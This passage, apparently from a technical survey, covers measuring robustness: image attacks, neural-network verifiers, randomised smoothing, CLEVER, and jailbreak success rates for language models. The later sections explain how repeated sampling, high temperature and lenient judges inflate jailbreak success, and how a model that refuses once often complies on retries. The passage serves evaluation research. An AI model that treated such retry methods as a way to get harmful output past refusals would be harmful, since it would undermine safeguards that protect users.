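The ensembles contain only attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't give faithful results for models with misleading gradients or steps that have no derivative. On such a model, every attack in the pool can fail in the same way and still score close to 1, because the frontier would be far too high. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes Square Attack, a black-box attack. Scionis and colleagues say that black-box attacks could join the pool, since the frontier needs only a distance for each image. AttackBench has the same gap and also covers only images. The ensembles' query limits also exclude the work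 of running every attack on the 17 models beforehand. That work is a form of tuning, though evaluators who use the finished ensembles don't have to repeat it.

### Does SDM meet the conditions?

Liu and colleagues present SDM as a new generation of gradient attack that outperforms Auto-PGD. SDM raises the probability of one wrong class in several stages, each with its own loss. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which each of four attacks fooled the network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All the networks have the same architecture, and MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training.

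| Training method | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner, adapted | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.28% | 56.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 49.37% | 53.70% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 47.66% | 50.63% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.96% | 49.28% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

The models, images, norm and success rule were the same for every attack. Chance doesn't explain SDM's lead over Auto-PGD. On the network with ordinary adversarial training, SDM alone succeeded on 151 images, and the totals imply that Auto-PGD alone succeeded on almost none. But a significant result only shows that SDM beat Auto-PGD as Liu and colleagues ran it.

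**Computation.** SDM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each took 500 steps in one run, while Auto-PGD took its 500 in ten runs of 50. Auto-PGD reaches a higher loss in longer runs. It might therefore have done better with one run of 500 steps or five of 100, but Liu and colleagues report neither.

Liu and colleagues tuned how SDM's steps are divided into cycles and stages by comparing success rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks trained with ordinary adversarial training and MART that also appear in their main results. They did not tune Auto-PGD in this way. The unequal tuning probably made little difference, because with 50 steps in total, the four divisions they tried gave success rates within about 0.1 points of one another. SDM also outperforms Auto-PGD on the HAT and LOAT networks, which they did not use for tuning.

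SDM starts each stage from the last point of the previous one and returns the last point of the final stage, rather than the best point it found. If it passes through an adversarial example but doesn't end on one, the success isn't counted. This can only make SDM look weaker than it is, so AttackBench's wrapper might raise its score.

The most serious problem is the choice of rival attacks. Auto-PGD seems to have used cross-entropy, since its results stay within about one point of PGD's on all four networks. The obvious rival is Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, which was already part of AutoAttack in 2020. Another is the Probability Margin Attack, which works directly with the margin between probabilities (*Don't Waste the Noise*, 2026). SDM works with the same margin in stages, because Liu and colleagues expect a direct search to get stuck. Without a comparison between SDM and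 the Probability Margin Attack, we can't tell whether the stages help or the margin alone accounts for the gain.

SDM's lead also depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, Auto-PGD overtakes SDM at large ℓ∞ budgets and at ℓ2 budgets of 1.5 and above. Their curves cross, like those of A and B in the four-image example.

The comparison with AutoAttack is more favourable to SDM. SDM's success rate averaged only 0.25 percentage points lower across eight networks, four of them for CIFAR-100, and it used 15% to 20% of the computation. On a large ImageNet model, SDM reached a success rate of 70.31% in 3.12 hours, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours to reach 70.52%. When Liu and colleagues replaced Auto-PGD with SDM in AutoAttack, the suite's success rate rose by an average of 0.41 points, so SDM finds some adversarial examples that the standard suite misses.

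SDM therefore looks like a useful addition to a pool of attacks for adversarially trained networks at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and it takes little compute. The evidence doesn't show that it is a stronger algorithm than Auto-PGD with a suitable loss. A fair test would run both for the same number of passes, with the same loss options and several seeds, on networks that neither had been tuned on.

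## Checking attacks against provable bounds

An attack can only give an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. A lower limit takes a proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for one input, that no change within the perturbation budget alters the correct label. The share of test inputs for which it succeeds is the model's certified accuracy, $\rho_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon)$. An input with a valid proof is robust and an input with an adversarial example isn't, so

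$$\rho_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \rho^*(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \rho_a(\varepsilon) .$$

Suppose a verifier proves that 55 of 100 inputs are safe, and attacks break 30, counting any that the model mislabels without an attack. Robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. The other 15 inputs are undecided because both the attacks and the verifier failed on them. If a longer run of the verifier proves 6 of them safe and a stronger attack breaks 4, the range shrinks to between 61% and 66%.

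### Exact verification

Most image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. If we knew which side of zero every unit's input was on, the network would be linear, and finding the worst permitted input would be easy. A verifier can therefore treat each combination of sides as a separate case. There are up to $2^k$ cases if $k$ units might switch sides.

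Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put all the cases into one optimisation problem. For a unit with output $y$ and an input $z$ known to lie between $l$ and $u$, they add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a) .$$

With $a = 0$, the first and third conditions force $y$ to be 0. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. A standard solver then looks for a permitted input at which a wrong class has the highest logit. If it finds one, that input is an adversarial example. If it proves none exists, the original input is robust. This kind of verifier is called complete because, given enough time, it can determine whether any given input is robust.

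Most units need no such variable, because their inputs can't change sign within the budget. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier, had 107,496 units, but on average only about 1,900 of them could switch at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver left 0.31% of images undecided. The number of units that can switch affects the running time more than the total number does. Two classifiers for digits each had 4,804 units, but one had 121 that could switch and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

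Certified accuracy depends partly on how easy a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights in a 500-unit digit classifier to zero, including 80% of the first layer's weights. Certified accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. But the verifier found adversarial examples for slightly more images, so the upper bound on robust accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.0%. The pruned network was easier to verify, but there is no sign that it was more robust.

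### Bound propagation with branch and bound

An incomplete verifier saves time by computing a range that is guaranteed to contain all the network's possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. If even the worst value in the range gives the correct label, the input is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Take a network with a single input $x$, which the attacker can move from 0 to anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the correct class's lead over the other class be

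$$m(x) = 0.6 - \max(x, 0) + \max(2x - 1, 0) .$$

The simplest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so $m$ is at least −0.4, which is too low to rule out an adversarial example.

Linear bounds preserve each unit's dependence on the shared input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the first unit's output is at most $(x+1)/2$, and the second unit's output is at least $\alpha(2x-1)$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Choosing $\alpha = 1/4$ makes the terms in $x$ cancel and gives $m \ge -0.15$. This is tighter than the previous bound, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that $m$ is positive.

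The verifier now splits the problem at the first unit. If $x \le 0$, both units output 0 and $m$ is 0.6. If $x \ge 0$, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and choosing $\alpha = 1/2$ gives $m \ge 0.1$. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete. (The bound of 0.1 is exact, and the network reaches it at $x = 0.5$.)

For large networks, branch and bound repeatedly computes bounds, drops the cases it proves safe, and splits the rest. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs these steps in parallel on a GPU. Its α part optimises the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient ascent, and its β part adds the constraints from earlier splits to the new bounds. On small networks it can also use mixed-integer programming.

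Without splitting, the bounds can be very loose. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for small digit classifiers with ordinary training, the best ℓ∞ bound from the incomplete verifiers of the time was less than half the true minimal distance.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers attempt the same tasks on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of its results on image classifiers:

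| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved safe | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first three sets leave out images that simple bound propagation could verify, so a random sample would have fewer undecided cases. The perfect result on VGG-16 doesn't show that α,β-CROWN can verify ImageNet classifiers at the usual perturbation budgets, because some of the 18 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel.

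For another set of tasks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained to be easy to certify. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
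| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network could still be more robust. Across all six networks, the verifier failed to decide 2,994 images, and those images alone took about 830 hours of computing.

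At 8/255, the ranges are narrow, but both networks are much less robust than the leader on RobustBench, which keeps 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. But that figure is only an upper bound on the leader's robust accuracy, and RobustBench doesn't list a certified accuracy for it.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the competition's main track of 3,373 tasks, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported ones. Vibecheck, which researchers built with the coding agent Claude Code in two months, came a close second and gave none.

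The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 inputs safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its answers may be correct, but the people who proposed those tasks had warned that the tasks might not expose a faulty verifier. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the decision boundary can change from one computer to another.

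### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and predicts the most common label. The standard version, from 2019, uses normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. If the network gives the noisy copies the winning label with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

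$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. This lowers the winning label's probability the most when the decision boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$. In that case the probability falls from $p$ to $\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$.

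Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.989, which gives a radius of about 0.57, just above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only 3.8σ, or 0.95, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ.

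The guarantee is probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to about 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if the network is deployed without the noise and the vote. A larger σ can increase the radius, but the network then has to classify noisier images, which usually lowers accuracy.

The method is less useful under ℓ∞. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times the radius in the example. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, a change of 4/255 to each has an ℓ2 length of 6.1.

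### How far attacks fall short of the true minimum

On small networks, researchers can find the true minimal distance and compare attacks with it. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for Carlini and Wagner's attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. For ten images, they targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, giving 90 cases. In each case, they started from the adversarial example the attack found and used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check whether a closer one existed. They then narrowed the minimal distance to within 0.001 by binary search.

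| Network and norm | Cases solved, out of 90 | Average distance, attack | Average distance, proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's adversarial examples were close to the minimum distance on average, but in many cases the closest one was 30% or 40% nearer. For a picture of a 9, the gap was between 21% and 47%, depending on the target label. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. Starting with a small step toward the closest example fixed this, but random steps hardly helped. Restarts from nearby random points may therefore miss the same examples.

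The attack still estimated almost correctly how much adversarial training helped. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances gave a factor of 4.3. The proofs also showed that adversarial training made the network less robust in 7 of the 35 cases.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on whole test sets. The table covers four digit classifiers with the same 4,804-unit architecture, each trained for a different ℓ∞ budget. The last column is the share of images that the network labelled correctly and for which PGD found no adversarial example within the budget, although one existed.

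| Budget ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 43% |

PGD nearly always succeeded when an adversarial example lay close to the image, but often failed when the nearest one was only just within the budget. When the nearest one is that far away, few starting points lead to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a network could look robust to PGD simply because most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the tested budget.

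PGD's overestimate of robust accuracy didn't grow with the size of the network. On the CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 23.5%, when the true figure was at most 22.7%. But this classifier labelled only 27% of unaltered images correctly, which left few to attack, and PGD still missed about a fifth of the vulnerable ones.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, searches for counterexamples with PGD alone. It broke 33 inputs on the CIFAR-100 networks, and no other tool broke more. On the TinyImageNet network it broke 35, while the best tool broke 39. The undecided inputs could also have counterexamples that no tool found. On artificial tasks designed to hide counterexamples from attacks like PGD, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. PGD can therefore do well on ordinary image classifiers and still fail completely on a network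 built to defeat it.

An evaluator can't use these gaps to correct estimates for larger models, for instance by assuming that a large network's true minimal distance is 12% below an attack's estimate. Reluplex solved fewer than half of the ℓ∞ cases on the ordinary network, and the gaps may differ in the unsolved cases. Current attacks are also stronger than the versions tested in 2017, which should narrow the gaps, but gradient masking could make them far wider. Carlini and colleagues suggest applying a new defence to a small network first and verifying it there. They argue that a defence that fails on large networks will probably fail on the small one too, but that success on the small one doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

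### The CLEVER score

For networks too large to verify, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate a lower bound on the minimal distance without running an attack. Their score, CLEVER, extends the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers. Let $g(x)$ be the correct class's lead over one wrong class. If the length of its gradient never exceeds $L$ within a distance $R$ of the image, the lead can't shrink faster than $L$ per unit of distance. An attacker who wants that wrong class must therefore change the image by at least

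$$\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right), \qquad L = \max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(x')\|_q .$$

For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so within $R$ the bound equals the exact distance. For a deep network the bound is valid, but nobody can compute $L$ exactly, because that would mean checking every point in the ball. CLEVER estimates it:

1. It picks 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the length of the gradient at each, and keeps the largest.
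2. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory predicts this shape for the maxima of many quantities that have an upper limit. The fitted distribution's upper end is the estimate of $L$.
4. It divides the lead by this estimate and caps the result at $R$. For an untargeted score, it takes the smallest result over all the wrong classes.

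If the lead is 2, the largest sampled gradient has length 4.6, and the fitted upper end is 5, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Using the largest sample instead would give 2/4.6 ≈ 0.43. Sampling can only underestimate $L$, and so overestimate the distance. The fitted distribution is meant to correct for this.

Most scores were below the distances that attacks found, as lower bounds should be. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, compared with an average distance of 0.195 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But on the ImageNet network Inception v3, the score exceeded the attack's ℓ2 distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The score was not a lower bound for those images, although Weng and colleagues say the differences were small.

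In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't prove it. Gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate robustness, just as it can make attacks fail. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs to a few levels, every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated $L$ is then also zero, so the score rises to its cap even if a small change to the image would alter the network's label.

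CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. They also expected the random samples to reach beyond any small region of masked gradients around the image. For steps without a derivative, such as rounding, they proposed using BPDA, as attackers do.

The reply covers several common kinds of masking but not Goodfellow's main point. Random samples can still miss a small region with steep gradients, which makes the score too high without any warning. On the k-winners-take-all network, for example, even distant sampling would capture only the slopes of the tiny plateaus and miss the jumps between them. The evaluator also has to notice that a step needs an approximation and choose a suitable one, much as in designing an adaptive attack. A high CLEVER score therefore can't replace a proof, and if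 an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score, the score is too high for that image.

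## Attack success rates for language models

Attacks and verifiers for image classifiers rely on a set of permitted changes that a computer can check, but text has no agreed measure of distance. Inserting "not" into a sentence adds three letters and reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Tests of language models therefore usually let the attacker submit any text, so they have no perturbation budget, minimal distance or curve of robust accuracy against ε.

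Evaluators instead report an attack success rate (ASR), usually the share of the attacker's goals that an attack achieves. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a jailbreak test, each goal is a specific harmful request. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.

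An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, but a language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Language model outputs are also harder to score. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas a judge has to decide whether a page of text fulfils a harmful request. The judge can be a person, a list of rules or another model. Anyone can verify an adversarial image by running the classifier on it, but verifying a jailbreak also requires a reliable judge.

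### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as an opinion poll estimates the share of voters who support a party. Four choices fix that probability:

- the goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the test should represent;
- the conditions, such as the model's settings, what the attacker knows, and whether the attacker may adapt to the defence;
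- the success criterion, which defines what kind of response counts as harmful;
- the counting rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one success or failure per goal.

The test uses a list of requests to represent the full range of goals and a judge to apply the success criterion approximately. Two attack success rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

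An attack's measured success rate can be misleading if the test requests don't clearly call for prohibited answers. Chu and colleagues published a benchmark in 2024 with 160 requests that supposedly violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's ten requests about political activities and found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones. Several asked only whether the model was able to do something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers.

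### Counting rules

Suppose an evaluator tries three attack prompts on each of four goals. The first prompt succeeds on goals 1 and 2, the second on goal 3 and the third on goal 1. Nothing succeeds on goal 4. The same twelve results give three different success rates:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts | 4 of 12 attempts | 33% |
| Best single prompt | 2 of 4 goals | 50% |
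| At least one success per goal | 3 of 4 goals | 75% |

Papers use the name "Top-1" for both the second and third rules. The second rate also depends on which goals the evaluator used to pick the best prompt. If the evaluator picked it using the same four goals, the prompt will probably do worse on new ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the counting rule can matter with a comparison from 2023. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG got one response per goal. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in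 392 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98 .$$

The two figures therefore can't show which attack is more effective. The comparison would be fairer if GCG also got 392 tries, using prompts from different steps of its search.

Huang and colleagues also argued that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 100 requests. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under almost all the settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose with the temperature. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with one in five requests and never with the others. The success rate is then 20%, regardless of the number of responses per request. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance of success on each response, the success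 rate with one response is still 20%, but with 49 responses practically every request succeeds at least once.

### Asking again as a baseline

Repetition alone can raise the success rate, so a new jailbreak should have to beat unmodified requests given the same number of tries. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per goal but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, the unmodified requests succeeded on 31% of goals. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% and most of the others below 60%, although with a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, so 83% overstates how often the model did something harmful. The jailbreaks' scores are inflated for the same reason, so the baseline still casts doubt on how much most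 of them added beyond repetition.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect on Llama 2 7B at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 unmodified requests once each and none succeeded, but when they sent each request 100 times, the success rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. In an informal check by hand, it was about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

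Changing the number of tries allowed per goal can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna 7B, the Rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. When both were limited to five responses per goal, DeepInception reached 66% and Rewriting fell to 16%. Both gaps are larger than the sampling error for 50 goals, which is up to 14 percentage points for a single rate. But Nguyen and colleagues had also cut Rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Rewriting also makes extra calls to a model to revise and check its prompts, so the two attacks can use different amounts of computation for the same number of responses.

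### How much the judge matters

The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases. Any response without one of these phrases counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a trained classifier and with a language model, Qwen3-30B, that followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT. Those instructions give a refusal a score of zero and rate other responses by how specific and convincing they are. The table shows the success rates of four of their eight attacks, averaged over three models:

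| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first attack, which involves translation, ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it. The judges differ in more than overall strictness, because the classifier counts fewer successes than Qwen3 on DeepInception. The table shows that the judges disagree, but determining which is most accurate would require human labels for the individual responses.

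Changing the judge can change the ranking of models as well as that of attacks. In the appendix to a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, their jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal, the expected measured rate is

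$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) .$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. These figures fit a judge with the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured success rate |
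|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

A reader would conclude that the second model is safer, although only the judge's errors differ. This can happen even when the same judge scores both models and is equally accurate on each.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

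$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} .$$

For the first model, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each model and each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each, and note that papers rarely do so.

Error rates can also differ between subjects. The team behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The two agreed on 89.0% of attempts, but the automated evaluators missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks truly succeeded on 30% of goals in both fields, and the judge made no other errors, the measured rates would be 20% and 27%. The model would appear safer in biology than in cybersecurity.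 (The human labellers weren't experts in these subjects, so some of their labels may be wrong too.)

The formula covers one response per goal. If an attack gets many tries per goal and one success is enough, false positives accumulate. Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. After 100 tries per goal, the measured success rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack that makes more attempts therefore has more chances to be credited with a false success.

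### Judges compared with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well automated judges assess responses to attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ran five attacks on four open models with about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. One of the attacks repeated the unmodified request. They kept only the responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

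Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. The other 5,205 were false positives. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing, and their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. For unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

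For Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so a different threshold for calling a response harmful wouldn't have helped much. Combining the judges' scores didn't solve the problem either, because the judges often made the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

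These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. The researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

That correction applies to an evaluation that stops at the first flagged response. If an attack has produced several flagged responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher. With a precision of 22% and ten flagged responses, that chance would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%, if the judge's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. Still, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request to raise the chance that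 at least one is harmful.

The other judges' "near chance" result applies to a difficult subset of responses, because StrongREJECT had already filtered out refusals and other responses it classified as harmless. The study therefore doesn't give the judges' error rates on all responses, which the formula needs. It also doesn't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had filtered out.

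Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports much better results for six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set has 400 responses and includes refusals. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini without refusals, of which 73 were real successes. These are the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
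|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench | 88.3% | not given here |
| JailbreakBench | not given here | 85.5% |

JADES breaks a request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, while JailbreakBench uses a single verdict from a model. JailbreakBench's 85.5% accuracy on the second set is only 7.5 points above the 78% that a judge would get by calling every response a failure. More than a third of the responses in that set that JailbreakBench flagged as successful attacks were failures.

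Refusals alone don't explain the gap between the two studies, since Mu's second set has none and its share of real successes is also 22%. But that set wasn't limited to responses that had already misled a judge. Mu also ran five of the six judges on a newer language model, and used different attacks and target models. Mu's two sets come from the papers that introduced JADES and JailMeter, two of the six judges, so their labels may favour those judges' definitions of success. The studies suggest that a judge can work well on one set of responses and badly on another, so evaluators need human labels for responses from their own tests.

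### Predicting success over many attempts

A determined attacker may try thousands of times, but evaluators can rarely run that many attempts per goal. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to extrapolate from about 100. They assume that attempts are independent and that each goal has its own probability θ of success per attempt. The chance that all $N$ attempts on a goal fail is then $(1-\theta)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

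The average over many goals shrinks more slowly, because the hardest goals make up more and more of what is left. Suppose a third of the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%:

| Attempts | Still unbroken, 10% goals | Still unbroken, 1% goals | Still unbroken, 0.1% goals | Still unbroken, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
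| 100 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 12% |

Feng and colleagues assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. Because each attempt is a trial with two possible outcomes, which statisticians call a Bernoulli trial, this is a Beta-Bernoulli model. Averaging the chance of failure over all goals gives

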